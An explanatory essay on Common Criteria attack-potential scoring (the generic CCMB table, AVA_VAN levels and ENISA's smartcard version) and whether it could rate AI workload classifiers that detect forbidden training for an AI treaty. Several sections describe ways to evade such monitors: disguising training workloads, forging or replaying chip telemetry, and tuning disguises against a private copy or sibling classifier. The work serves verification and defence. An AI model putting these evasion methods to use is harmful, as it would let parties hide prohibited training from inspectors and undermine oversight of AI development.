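# Attack-potential ratings from Common Criteria as a model for certifying AI workload classifiers under a treaty

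## Security certification and AI workload classifiers

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as databases, operating systems and smartcards. Testers follow the methodology in a companion document, ISO/IEC 18045. Under it, a tester who finds a way to break a product scores how much time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment the attack takes. The certificate includes a grade for the strength of attacker the product withstands.

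A workload classifier is a relatively new kind of program that uses measurements from AI chips, such as power draw, to classify what the chips are doing as training a model, running one, or something else. Some proposals for international agreements on AI would restrict training but not other uses of chips. Parties to such an agreement would need a classifier or an equivalent, and they would need to know how hard it is to fool. They could express that difficulty in several ways, one of which is the attack-potential rating from Common Criteria.

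### How a passport chip gets its certificate

The governments of the United States, Canada, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands drew up Common Criteria in 1994 from earlier American, Canadian and European schemes (Sun, Li and colleagues, *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria*, 2022). The November 2022 edition has five parts. New editions of three of them, and of the methodology, came out in May 2026, according to *May 2026* (2026), a notice from the standards seller iTeh.

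The chip in an electronic passport holds personal and sometimes biometric data, which it should release only to a reader that can prove it is authorized. On 23 June 2026, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, 2026) issued a certificate for one such product, CardOS V6.0 ID R1.2. Three organizations were involved in the certification.

The manufacturer, Eviden Germany, makes the claim. Under Common Criteria the vendor writes a *security target*, which lists the threats the product counters, its assumptions about the product's surroundings and the security functions the product offers. The security target also sets the boundary of the *target of evaluation*, the product or part of a product that the certification covers. Nobody tests what lies outside that boundary. A vendor working alone could set itself requirements that are easy to meet, which is one reason to have *protection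 profiles*, standard requirements for a type of product that are usually written by its users. The Eviden chip conforms to five of them, two for travel documents and three for devices that create electronic signatures.

An evaluation laboratory, in this case TÜV Informationstechnik in Essen, tests the claim. It studies the design and the developer's own tests, attacks the product, and delivers a technical report with a verdict. The certification body, here BSI, reviews that work and issues the certificate. Common Criteria covers only the evaluation. National and European schemes add certification, mainly to keep laboratories consistent with one another.

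Rohani (2025), in *ePassport configuration of SECORA™ ID S Infineon Applet*, describes the attack testing of a comparable Infineon chip, which the Dutch certification body TrustCB certified. The laboratory, SGS Brightsight in Delft, examined the chip's implementation for possible weaknesses and then spent one week on attacks, half of it on software attacks and half on perturbation, which means physically disturbing the chip so that it makes errors. It found no vulnerability it could exploit. A week is short, but this was a re-certification, and the same laboratory had evaluated an earlier version. A thirteen-page summary is public, but the full technical report is confidential because it contains proprietary information.

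### What the certificate asserts

The German certificate carries two grades. The first, EAL 4, is an *evaluation assurance level* on a scale from 1 to 7, and it indicates how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. Sun and colleagues stress that it does not measure how secure the product is. The second, AVA_VAN.5, is the highest of five levels for vulnerability analysis. Each AVA_VAN level corresponds to an *attack potential* that the product must resist, and the general model in Common Criteria (2022) defines attack potential as a "measure of the effort needed to exploit a vulnerability". AVA_VAN is therefore the relevant grade for rating a classifier by the attackers it can withstand. European and national rules require at least EAL 4 with AVA_VAN.5 for the software in identity-document chips, according to *The new paradigm of security certification* (2020) by the industry association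 Eurosmart.

A product can receive a Common Criteria certificate despite known weaknesses if only an attacker above the certified attack potential could exploit them. Common Criteria calls these weaknesses *residual vulnerabilities*. The grade therefore means that the laboratory found no working attack within the certified attack potential, though attacks above it may well exist.

The statement is also narrow. Infineon's chip supports more than one protocol for giving a passport reader access to the data. Rohani reports AVA_VAN.5 for the chip when it uses PACE, but the result for the older protocol, BAC, does not include that grade. The rating did not cover the strength of the cryptographic algorithms, and some of the available key sizes are too small to stop an attacker with high attack potential. Germany's BSI limits its certificate to one version of the product in one evaluated configuration,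 sets an expiry date of 22 June 2031, and disclaims any endorsement or warranty.

Even within those limits, buyers under Common Criteria are responsible for checking that the threats in the security target match their own, that they can provide the operating environment the vendor assumed, and that they follow the vendor's guidance. If any of these conditions fails, they cannot rely on the result. A vulnerability discovered later can also invalidate it. The condition about the operating environment is awkward for a treaty, because the classifier would run in a data center that belongs to the party under suspicion.

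An AI workload classifier seems to qualify formally as a target of evaluation, because Common Criteria covers hardware, firmware and software, and even allows for a unique technology that will never become a product. But the standard also warns that unsuitable methods or inappropriate products can produce meaningless results. It is harder to say whether scores that testers developed for products like chips and firewalls are still meaningful for a statistical model that attackers try to fool by disguising their workloads.

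### Why a treaty would need a classifier

States are more likely to accept limits on AI if they can check that others keep to them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe verification as involving a Prover, who tries to show compliance, and a Verifier, who examines the evidence. They conclude that rules about what data centers compute cannot be verified today, but could be after about five years of serious effort.

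*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes two main violations to look for. The first is a data center that breaks the agreement's limits on such sites, perhaps because nobody declared it. Satellite images or customs records may reveal it. The second is a forbidden training run, which can take place inside a known data center. In that case, inspectors have already found the chips but must work out what they are doing, while the owner is assumed to be trying to hide it.

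*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a proposal for an agreement that would monitor, and restrict or prohibit, training above certain amounts of computation while allowing inference. Switching off all the chips would be far easier to check, but it would also end every service that runs on existing models. If an agreement allows inference but limits training on the same hardware, somebody has to tell the two apart.

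*Inference* is the use of a finished model. An input goes through the network once, in a forward pass, to produce an output. *Training* produces the model. Each training step also begins with a forward pass. A backward pass then calculates how each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, should change to reduce the error. Finally, an optimizer update applies those changes.

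The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. If the forward pass takes *F* operations on a piece of text, training on that text takes about *F* + 2*F* = 3*F*, plus the update. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as the forward pass alone on the same text, and Rahman and Tajdari regard this as a physical constraint that no disguise can remove. They are right about the physics, but the ratio is hard to use because an inspector sees a chip's power draw without knowing how much text it processed. A chip that serves users all day can consume as much energy as one that trains for a third of the day.

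Classifiers therefore depend heavily on patterns over time. The optimizer update is the clearest sign of training, according to Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. Memory speed probably limits this phase, so the chip's power draw drops briefly, a pattern that inference does not produce.

### What the classifier reads, and how it decides

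Rahman and Tajdari use nine readings that NVIDIA's management software, NVML, already provides, and take them once a second:

- how busy the processor and the memory are, and how much memory is in use;
- power draw and temperature;
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory;
- data traffic to and from the chip.

None of the software's nine signals exposes the model, its training data or the code, which matters a great deal to companies and militaries that would never let an inspector see them. Gargiulo and Kulp use a current probe instead, clamped around the power supply of a single chip and sampled ten million times a second. The probe yields only one signal, but it is far more detailed than the software's, and the inspector can own the probe.

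Whichever signal they choose, the designers record known workloads, label the recordings, and fit a statistical model to the labelled data. Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 such recordings and fitted a random forest, which combines the outputs of 400 decision trees to estimate the probability that a stretch of readings (30 seconds in their main results) comes from training. The classifier's operator then picks the probability at which it raises an alarm. A low threshold gives a high *detection rate*, the share of forbidden workloads flagged, but also a high *false-alarm rate*, the share of permitted workloads wrongly flagged. A treaty inspector and a cloud company with paying customers would probably choose different thresholds, so a claim about a classifier's performance means little without a fixed threshold.

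Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, works on an alternative in which the inspector records the operator's declared, permitted work and later flags anything that departs from the recording. This method does not need examples of forbidden training, but the operator must not have corrupted the recording.

### Two kinds of evader

An *evader* is a party that tries to make forbidden training look like a permitted workload. The literature mostly considers two kinds, which differ in what they control.

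Tenants who rent chips from a cloud company choose which programs to run, but the company controls the hardware and the underlying system software, and therefore the measurements. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued that cloud companies could recognize large-scale training from non-confidential data that they mostly have already, but listed robustness to evasion among the problems still to solve. A tenant might also split a training run across several companies to stay under a reporting threshold, and catching that depends on each company's ability to classify its own share.

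An operator owns the chips and controls all the software on them. This is the case that matters for a treaty, since the operator may be a state or a company acting with a state's approval. Besides disguising the work, an operator can falsify the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that software under the operator's control could report invented values, or replay the readings of an authorized workload while a hidden one runs, and that no improvement to the classifier would help. Rahman and Tajdari accept this, and their results for operators assume hardware that prevents anyone from altering the counters or feeding false data to the monitor. An inspector's own probe avoids the problem of forged counters, but it requires physical access and probably a continuous presence on site.

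If the boundary of the target of evaluation encloses only the classifier, a state could cheat by feeding it false readings even though the certificate is correct. Extending the boundary to the sensor and the channel that carries the data would give the laboratory much more to attack, but would make its verdict more useful to a treaty partner.

### Honest accuracy and resistance to an adversary

Rahman and Tajdari first tested a classifier fitted only to honest workloads. It averaged 97.6% accuracy on kinds of honest workload it had not seen before. They then tried to evade it by varying how busy the chip was, training at low intensity, and breaking up the regular timing of the work. The same classifier's accuracy ranged from 6% to 96%, depending on the disguise.

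The two results are consistent. The 97.6% is an average over workloads that nobody had designed to deceive, and an evader has no reason to pick a typical one. A competent evader with several disguises available will choose one that is caught 6% of the time over one that is caught 96% of the time.

Let *d*(*w*) be the detection rate for a training workload *w*. A test on honest training estimates the average of *d* over ordinary workloads. A treaty partner wants to know the minimum of *d* over *W*(*x*), the set of disguises that an evader could find and carry out with effort *x*. A high average over ordinary workloads sets no lower bound on this minimum. More effort can only add disguises to the set, so the minimum stays the same or falls as *x* grows. Any detection rate against an evader who adapts therefore applies to some level of effort, whether or not the people who publish it state that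 level.

Retraining helps, but the results still cover only the disguises that Rahman and Tajdari had thought of. After they trained the classifier on the first disguises, it recognized all of them. When they held one back and trained on the others, detection ranged from 59% to 100%, compared with a low of 6% before retraining. Kimpson, in the newest of these studies, tested five evasion strategies but did not test an operator who tunes a strategy against the detector.

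Treaty negotiators would like to state that a classifier resists an adversary of a given strength. Passport authorities can already say something close to this about a chip, using AVA_VAN.5 to specify the strength. To say it about a classifier, negotiators would need a scale of adversary strength with defined levels, and evidence that the classifier meets the stated level.

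## How Common Criteria calculates attack potential

When testers find an attack that works, they must also judge how strong an attacker would need to be to carry it out. The usual method is in Annex B of the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), published by the Common Criteria Maintenance Board (CCMB). Testers give the attack points for each of five factors, add them up, and look up the total in a table of attack-potential bands. Nearly all the difficulty is in judging what the attack requires.

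Certification bodies can prescribe other values for particular technologies, as they do for smartcards. CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) corrects cross-references in Annex B but does not change its point values.

### The five factors

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day; 1 for up to a week; 2 for up to two weeks; 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
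| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unnecessary or unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none (no points: the attack is impossible in practice) |
| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

*Elapsed time* covers the whole job: noticing that a weakness may exist, developing a method, and carrying out the attack.

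*Expertise* means general skill that carries over from one product to another, such as familiarity with Internet protocols or the Unix operating system. A proficient person knows the security behavior of this type of product. An expert also understands the underlying algorithms and hardware, and knows the techniques for devising new attacks. Several proficient people working together still count as proficient. Testers use the "multiple experts" rating only when different steps of an attack need experts in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography.

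*Knowledge of the target* means information about this particular product, and it has four levels. Anyone can find public information on the Internet. The developer shares restricted information with other organizations under a non-disclosure agreement, keeps sensitive information within specific teams, and limits critical information to a few individuals. The level depends on both the document and the product. For example, the design of an open-source product may be public, while the source code of a closed-source product may be sensitive or critical.

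*Window of opportunity* covers access to the product and the risk of detection. Access is easy if the attack needs less than a day and fewer than ten copies of the product, and moderate if it needs less than a month and fewer than a hundred copies. It is difficult if the attack needs at least a month or at least a hundred copies. The number of copies matters because some attacks on hardware destroy the device. An attack scores zero on this factor if the attacker faces no risk of detection and can easily get enough copies.

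*Equipment* is standard if the attacker already has it or can readily get it, such as a simple script from the Internet. Specialised equipment takes some but not undue effort to buy or build. CCMB puts power-analysis tools and hundreds of PCs linked over the Internet in this class. Bespoke equipment may need special production, be very expensive, or be subject to distribution controls. "Multiple bespoke" applies when separate steps need different kinds of bespoke equipment.

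Testers may choose values in between. An attack that uses up twenty copies of a product, for example, could score anything from 1 to 4 for opportunity. The highest possible total is 19 + 8 + 11 + 10 + 9 = 57.

### From points to a grade

Each AVA_VAN level requires the product to withstand attackers up to a stated band of attack potential. At the two lowest levels the band is Basic. It rises to Enhanced-Basic at AVA_VAN.3, to Moderate at AVA_VAN.4 and to High at AVA_VAN.5. A product fails a level if any attack in that band or a lower one succeeds.

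| Points for a successful attack | Attack potential it requires | AVA_VAN levels still open to the product |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | none |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | 1 to 4 |
| 25 and over | Beyond High | 1 to 5 |

The laboratory first lists the possible *attack paths*, each a complete sequence of steps that would defeat the product's security. It analyses and scores each path on paper, and runs a test where necessary to check the analysis. It then looks up the level that corresponds to the score of each path that succeeded. The product fails if even one of these paths contradicts the claimed level.

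Let *s*(*p*) be the total score of path *p*. The product's resistance is then

*R* = min *s*(*p*), taken over all paths *p* that succeed.

AVA_VAN.5 requires *R* to be at least 25, AVA_VAN.4 at least 20, AVA_VAN.3 at least 14, and the two lowest levels at least 10. In CCMB's example, a vendor claims AVA_VAN.5 and the laboratory finds a successful path worth 21 points. That score is in the High band, below the required 25, so the product fails. It could still hold AVA_VAN.4 if no other successful path scores below 20. The lowest-scoring successful path sets the grade, no matter how many other attacks the product defeats.

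A vendor uses the same table to score all the attacks that the product must survive, then claims a level that covers the *highest* total. The laboratory later looks for the *lowest* total among the attacks that succeed.

A laboratory can take the minimum only over the attack paths it has thought of. If it misses a path with a lower score, the *R* it calculates will be too high. So if the scores are accurate, an incomplete search can overstate the product's resistance but can't understate it. A classifier's worst-case detection rate has the same problem.

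For this reason, the AVA_VAN levels also set how thoroughly the laboratory must search for weaknesses. AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 assume the same attacker, but at AVA_VAN.1 the laboratory mainly searches public sources for known weaknesses, while at AVA_VAN.2 it also does its own analysis. At AVA_VAN.3 it concentrates on parts of the design that raised concerns. At AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 it must work through all the design evidence according to a plan, and at AVA_VAN.5 this evidence includes the implementation itself, such as source code. According to the summary of assurance levels in CCMB's errata, EAL 4 normally includes only AVA_VAN.3. The passport chips that combine EAL 4 with AVA_VAN.5 therefore face a threshold of 25 points instead of 14.

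Laboratories do not have to carry out every attack in full. For instance, if an experiment reveals some bits of a secret key, testers can estimate the effort needed to find the rest by brute force. They still have to show that the complete attack is realistic, which sometimes requires performing it.

If an attack succeeds but rates above the claimed level, the weakness it exploits is a residual vulnerability. At AVA_VAN.4, this could be a working attack worth 22 points. The laboratory describes the weakness in its technical report, along with the security requirement it breaks and the values for all five factors. But testers are not expected to look for these weaknesses. In *Scheme Note 22* (2020), the Swedish certification body CSEC narrows the task further by asking only for residual vulnerabilities in the next band up, reasoning that testers would typically not recognize harder ones. A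 short list of residual vulnerabilities is therefore weak evidence that few exist.

### Guessing a pass number

Annex B works through one example, in which users of a network log in at widely scattered terminals with a pass number of four to six digits. They may not repeat a digit or choose a run such as 76543. Nothing effectively controls who can reach a terminal or how long they stay there.

The terminal locks for an hour after six failed attempts. However, the count of failures resets after five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without triggering the lock.

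CCMB assumes the worst case, in which the user has chosen only four digits. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 four-digit numbers with no repeated digit. Excluding the seven rising runs and seven falling runs leaves 5,026. On average the attacker finds the right number halfway through, after 2,513 guesses. At one guess a minute this takes about 42 hours.

A layman can carry out this attack with standard equipment and no inside knowledge, so expertise, equipment and knowledge each score 0. The attack takes 42 hours, which is more than a day but less than a week, so elapsed time scores 1. CCMB gives the total as 1.

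That total does not quite follow from the table. The example describes access to the terminal as easy, which adds a point and would make the total 2. Strictly, easy access means less than a day and the attacker needs 42 hours at the keyboard, so access would be moderate and the total 5. The published total of 1 is correct only if access is unlimited, which is arguably the best description of unguarded terminals. CCMB also calls the result too low to count as Basic, although Basic starts at 0 in its own table.

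None of this changes the verdict, because any total from 0 to 9 rules out every AVA_VAN level. But a careful reader can defend three different totals for this attack, even though it is about as simple as an attack can be. If the total were near 25, a disagreement of that size would determine whether the product gets AVA_VAN.5.

Suppose the vendor in this example strengthens the product by requiring six digits. There are then 151,190 permitted numbers, and the average attack takes about 52 days. That is thirty times as much work, but the score for time rises only from 1 to 7. If access is unlimited, the total is 7, which is still Basic. If someone might notice an attacker spending 52 days at a terminal, access counts as difficult, the total is 17, and the product could hold AVA_VAN.3.

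Even then, the laboratory would need to look for an easier attack. The lock applies to the terminal, so if nothing limits guesses per user, an attacker with helpers at ten terminals could finish in a little over five days. Time then scores 1 and moderate access scores 4, for a total of 5 points, which puts the product back in the Basic band. A laboratory that had considered only one terminal would have rated the product too high.

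### Adding factors that can replace one another

CCMB acknowledges that the five factors are not independent. For instance, expertise or better equipment can often substitute for time. Adding the factors together may therefore seem odd, because it treats them as if they were independent.

I think the objection is weaker than it looks, because each total describes one particular way of carrying out the attack.

 

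Suppose a proficient attacker with standard tools needs three months, for 3 + 0 + 10 = 13 points, while an expert with specialised equipment needs two weeks, for 6 + 4 + 2 = 12. The tester uses the lower total. Substituting expertise and equipment for time is then a choice between totals, and adding the points within each total is reasonable.

The fixed equivalences between factors are a more serious problem. Between one month and four, each extra month of work adds 3 points, as does the step from proficient to expert or from public to restricted information. The table therefore treats an expert as equivalent to one extra month of work in every attack on every product. In some attacks an expert would save an afternoon, and in others a less skilled person would never succeed. CCMB gives no derivation for the values and says they are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjustment for the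 technology and its environment. For deep learning, the proposal in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (from the British standards body, not the German office) rules out using the generic table without changes or extra guidance.

The scale also has ceilings. An attack that takes seven months scores 19 for time, and so does one that takes ten years. An attack that a layman can carry out with only time and unlimited access therefore never scores more than 19, which is Moderate. There are no further bands above 25 points, so the grade does not distinguish an attack that barely exceeds High from one that scores 57.

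Time and opportunity overlap, which can sharply raise the total. A layman's attack that needs seven months of continuous access to the product scores 19 if nobody is watching, and the product fails AVA_VAN.4. If the attacker risks detection, access counts as difficult and adds 10 points. The total of 29 is Beyond High, so the attack no longer prevents the product from passing AVA_VAN.5.

The table has no factor for luck. In the pass-number example, CCMB converts the small chance that each guess succeeds into an average time, but this works only when the attacker can keep trying. If an attack depends on an unlikely event that the attacker cannot repeat at will, testers may depart from the calculated rating and justify the change.

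Finally, CCMB warns that several vulnerabilities may each indicate high resistance but together justify a lower rating, because one can make another easier to exploit. For example, an attack might score 27 points, 11 of them for critical knowledge of the design. If a second weakness lets a proficient person extract that design in a few days, the combined attack may score far less than 27. In principle, the rule that the lowest-scoring attack path sets the rating covers such combinations, but somebody has to think of them, and their number grows quickly with the number of weaknesses.

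### Motivation and surroundings

CCMB describes attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but the table has no points for motivation. It is hard to infer the likelihood of an attack from an attacker's motivation, except at the extremes, and the value of what the product protects is also subjective. Motivation does affect how much skill and equipment an attacker will use. A determined attacker will probably acquire them, while a skilled but indifferent one may not bother.

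Motivation comes in earlier, when somebody decides which attackers the product must withstand. Whoever writes the protection profile knows where buyers will use the product and may quantify that motivation. This division of labour seems sensible, because a laboratory can study a product but has no special insight into what an adversary wants. But an AVA_VAN.4 certificate leaves open whether AVA_VAN.4 is enough. The parties to a treaty would have to decide that themselves, based on how badly they think the other side wants to cheat.

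The entry "none" for window of opportunity also depends on something outside the product. It looks like the step after "difficult", but it adds no points. It removes the path from the calculation, because something in the product's intended surroundings makes the attack impossible. CCMB gives several examples:

- An attack needs two weeks of access, but regular patrols would discover the attacker sooner.
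- An attack on a key takes two weeks, but the owner changes the key every week.
- An attack will very probably destroy the device, and the attacker can get only one.

The patrols don't repair the weakness, so if the owner moves the product to an unguarded building, the attack becomes possible again and its points count. CCMB therefore does not accept the patrol argument for products that attackers can reach over a network or whose physical surroundings are unknown. CCMB's errata restored a missing instruction on this point for AVA_VAN.5. Testers may drop a weakness from consideration if measures in the surroundings, such as a rule that only authorized users can touch the product, prevent its use, but they must record their reasons.

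### When somebody publishes an attack

Publication can lower an attack's score even if the product doesn't change. Suppose an expert (6 points) with sensitive design information (7) and specialised equipment (4) spends three months (10) on an attack that needs easy access (1). The total is 28, so the product can qualify for AVA_VAN.5. The expert then publishes the design details and a program that automates the hard steps. Now a proficient person (3) with public information (0) and the same equipment (4) needs a week (1) and easy access (1). The total is 9, so the product no longer qualifies for any level.

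An attack's rating can depend heavily on whether the product's source code is secret. In *The Proactive Face of Cybersecurity*, Andrukiewicz and Krawiec (2025) score a test that their Polish laboratory devised for software that authorizes remote electronic signatures. The testers set up a fake source of signing requests to see whether the system would sign something no user had approved. Using a French variant of the table, the laboratory gave the attack 7 points for time, 8 for multiple experts, 11 for critical knowledge, 1 for access and 2 for specialised software, a total of 29. It gave the 11 points because the testers had read the source code. If that code were public, the total would be 18, or Moderate on CCMB's scale. CCMB's own table gives specialised equipment 4 points instead of 2, which would raise the total to 20, or High. If the attack worked, the product could hold AVA_VAN.4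 with the attack rated at 20 points, but not at 18.

One may object that a security grade should not change when the product has not. The objection matters in practice because the score also affects which weaknesses get fixed. Ruiz Gualda (2009), an evaluator, pointed out in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch* that an attack that scores above the certified level leads to no improvement in the product. The vendor can leave the weakness in place as a residual vulnerability. If somebody later publishes an easy way to exploit it, ordinary attackers can use a known weakness in a certified product.

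Ruiz Gualda also argued that laboratories lag behind real attackers, whose resources he treated as unlimited. At AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, testers are not expected to know about attacks from specific conference papers or detailed university theses, but attackers can read those papers whatever level the vendor has paid for. He concluded that ratings should match the attacks in circulation.

The reply is that attack potential measures the effort an attacker needs, which depends on more than the product. Publication reduces that effort, and CCMB notes that freely available attack tools can make up for a lack of expertise. If the score stayed at 28 after the tool appeared, buyers would believe that their product resisted people who could break it within a week. On this view, the score should fall, and it is a mistake to read an old certificate as if it were new.

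Certification bodies can keep the rating current up to the day they issue it. CSEC, for example, asks laboratories to search the public databases again if more than 30 days pass between the vulnerability assessment and the final report. But the calculation has no step for updating the rating after it is issued.

The reply is right about what the number means, but it implies that a rating needs a date and may depend partly on secrecy. Up to 11 of the 25 points needed for AVA_VAN.5 can come from critical knowledge of the target, and a single leak could remove all of them. A laboratory could guard against this by assuming that the attacker knows the design and scoring knowledge at zero. The 28-point attack above would then score 21, and the product would fail AVA_VAN.5 even before any leak. This would protect the rating against a leak of the design, but not against a published tool, which would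 still reduce the time and expertise the attack requires.

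## How the calculation was adapted to smartcards and other products

The generic Common Criteria table gives an attack a single score that covers all the work from first suspecting a weakness to completing the break. A bank that issues millions of chip cards also needs to know how hard the attack is to repeat. If an expert spends months extracting the secrets of one card and then publishes a script, the bank's losses depend on how much work thieves still have to do to use it on other cards. The smartcard community rewrote the table to score the first attack and its repetition separately.

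European laboratories now use the version of the calculation in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. It replaces the generic table for these products. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) added version 2 to the list of documents that apply under the EU's Common Criteria scheme, so the notice in the February 2025 text that it is a draft without legal force is out of date. The regulation took effect on 29 December 2025 and covers certifications that start from then on, but those already under way may use the earlier version. The download page, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), dates the final text to 16 December 2025.

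### Working out an attack and repeating it

*Identification* is the effort needed to create an attack and show that it works on the product, including building any equipment. It ends with a script that describes the attack step by step. *Exploitation* is the effort needed to repeat the attack on another copy of the product. ENISA assumes a different attacker does this using the script. The laboratory scores each phase for the whole attack path and adds the two scores.

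| Factor | Levels | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under an hour; a day; a week; a month; over a month; over four months | 0; 1; 2; 3; 5; 6 | 0; 3; 4; 6; 8; 10 |
| Expertise | layman; proficient; expert; multiple experts | 0; 2; 5; 7 | 0; 2; 4; 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | public; restricted; sensitive; critical; critical+ | 0; 2; 4; 6; 9 | 0; 2; 3; 5; not practical |
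| Copies needed | under 10; under 30; under 100; over 100 | 0; 1; 2; 3 | 0; 2; 4; 6 |
| Equipment | none; standard; specialised; bespoke; multiple bespoke | 0; 1; 3; 5; 7 | 0; 2; 4; 6; 8 |
| Special samples | public or not needed; restricted; sensitive; critical | 0; 2; 5; 9 | not allowed |

"Not practical" means that the attack would be useless to an attacker, so the product counts as resisting High attack potential on that path. Whether time makes an attack impractical depends on how people use the card. An attack that takes a week is useless if a bank deactivates a lost card's keys within days, but an attack may still be useful after a year if the card holds keys that the whole system shares. Where a laboratory needs a general figure, ENISA suggests three to five years, roughly the time before an issuer replaces a generation of cards.

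The script can make the second attack much easier. The first attacker may have to reverse-engineer a chip to find the exact moment and place to disturb it, but the script gives the second attacker both. Knowledge of the target seldom adds points to the exploitation score, because the script already contains what the first attacker learned. ENISA acknowledges that full sharing is a worst case, since rival criminal gangs might keep a profitable attack to themselves.

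Exploitation sometimes scores zero points. If every copy of a product contains the same master key and the first attacker extracts it, the attack script can include the key, and all the points must then come from identification. Leaving aside special samples and chip packages that are hard to remove, the identification column adds up to at most 6 + 7 + 9 + 3 + 7 = 32, and AVA_VAN.5, the top grade, requires 31. So a product can hardly ever reach that grade if it has a weakness that scores zero for exploitation, even if the weakness was very hard to find.

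Adding the identification and exploitation scores loses some of the information the smartcard community wanted. An attack that scores 24 for identification and 2 for exploitation gets the same grade as one that scores 12 and 14, although the first becomes far more dangerous once somebody publishes the script. ENISA adds the scores because the complete attack includes both phases. The laboratory's technical report lists them separately, but a buyer who reads only the AVA_VAN level can't tell which kind of attack determined the level.

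### Samples that only laboratories get

Laboratories can work faster with test chips that customers never receive. An *open sample* lets testers run their own software and may let them switch off some protections. A *sample with known secrets* contains a key that the testers know or can choose, so they can immediately check whether their measurements have revealed it.

Testers might, for example, look for a spot on a chip where a flash of light causes an error. The finished product may disable itself when it detects an attack, so a blind search could use up many chips. On an open sample, the testers can scan for weak spots without that risk, then attack the real product at the best one.

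A real attacker would have to steal an open sample or collude with somebody who has one, so the laboratory adds as many as 9 points for identification, depending on how closely the developer guards the samples. It also scores the attack without an open sample, and normally uses the lower total. For example, an expert (5 points) with restricted knowledge (2) and specialised equipment (3) might need less than a month (3) with a sensitive open sample (5), for a total of 18. Without the sample, the same expert might need more than a month (5) and fifty chips (2), for a total of 17, which the laboratory would use.

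The lower total has one exception. The laboratory rates an attack as not practical if the attack would be impractical without the sample, outsiders cannot freely get the sample, and the developer formally asserts that users of the finished product have no access to the function the sample offers.

Attacks that use supervised machine learning depend heavily on open samples, because the attacker trains a model on a device whose secrets are known before applying it to the target. But the attacker may not need a sample from the developer. ENISA tells laboratories to consider *sibling products*, which are products on the market that resemble the target but have fewer protections or more functions. If a sibling is easy to buy and could replace the open sample, the points for the sample fall.

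Someone who wants to fool a workload classifier is in a similar position. An evader with a copy of the classifier could test each disguise in private and keep only those that pass. An operator could also train its own classifier to serve as a sibling, since it can record as many labelled workloads as it likes on its own chips. Many points for special samples would therefore be hard to justify when the evader is an operator, even if the inspectors never release their classifier.

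### Secrecy, copies and prices

The smartcard table splits the generic table's top grade of secrecy into Critical and Critical+. Critical information is restricted to teams with a strict need to know, and scores 6 for identification. Critical+ information is known to only a few individuals, and scores 9. It may consist of huge design databases that nobody can interpret without the developer's tools, so even an attacker with inside help would probably be noticed while extracting anything useful. Evaluators usually have to read Critical+ information on the developer's premises.

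A vendor cannot earn these points just by labeling documents secret. ENISA requires an audit of the sites where the vendor keeps sensitive and critical information. The audit provides some evidence that the information was secret when the laboratory awarded the points, though it could still leak later.

The number of copies an attack needs replaces the generic factor for window of opportunity. The reasoning is that attackers can buy or otherwise obtain a card and then work on it for as long as they like. An attack may still need many cards, for instance because it succeeds only occasionally. If the manufacturer plans to make *n* copies, exploitation becomes impractical at 500 copies or at

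*n* / (1 + (log *n*)³), rounded down,

whichever is smaller. With 20,000 copies in existence the limit is 248. With 1,000 it is only 35, because an attacker would have trouble collecting many copies of a rare product. The limits for identification are higher, at 1,025 copies out of 20,000.

ENISA rates equipment by its purchase price. Equipment is standard up to €10,000, specialised from €10,000 to €200,000, and bespoke above that. A high-end graphics card counts as standard, a high-end oscilloscope as specialised and a high-end scanning electron microscope as bespoke. The bands apply to the price of each instrument or workstation, not the cost of the attack.

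Prices give laboratories a definite basis for agreeing on ratings, but they are an imperfect measure of how easily an attacker can get equipment. An attacker may be able to rent a microscope or use one at a university, and laboratories may reconsider a bespoke rating if the equipment can be rented. Experts also have to revise the list from time to time as prices fall and new tools appear.

### One attack in two tables

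Suppose an expert takes two months to work out an attack on a chip, using restricted information, specialised equipment and a few copies of the chip. A proficient person then follows the expert's script and repeats the attack within a day, using standard equipment.

| Factor | Generic table | Smartcard identification | Smartcard exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Expertise | 6 | 5 | 2 |
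| Knowledge of the target | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Opportunity or copies | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 21 | 15 | 7 |

The generic total of 21 is in the High band. The smartcard total is 15 + 7 = 22, which is in the Enhanced-Basic band, because the smartcard bands start at 16 for Basic, 21 for Enhanced-Basic, 25 for Moderate and 31 for High.

The gap is smaller than it looks from these labels, because the two tables label different things. "High" in the generic table describes the attacker who could carry out the attack, while "Enhanced-Basic" in the smartcard table describes the strongest attacker the product still resists. AVA_VAN levels allow a fair comparison. If this is the easiest attack that works, the product could hold AVA_VAN.4 under the generic table but only AVA_VAN.3 under the smartcard table, even though its smartcard score is one point higher.

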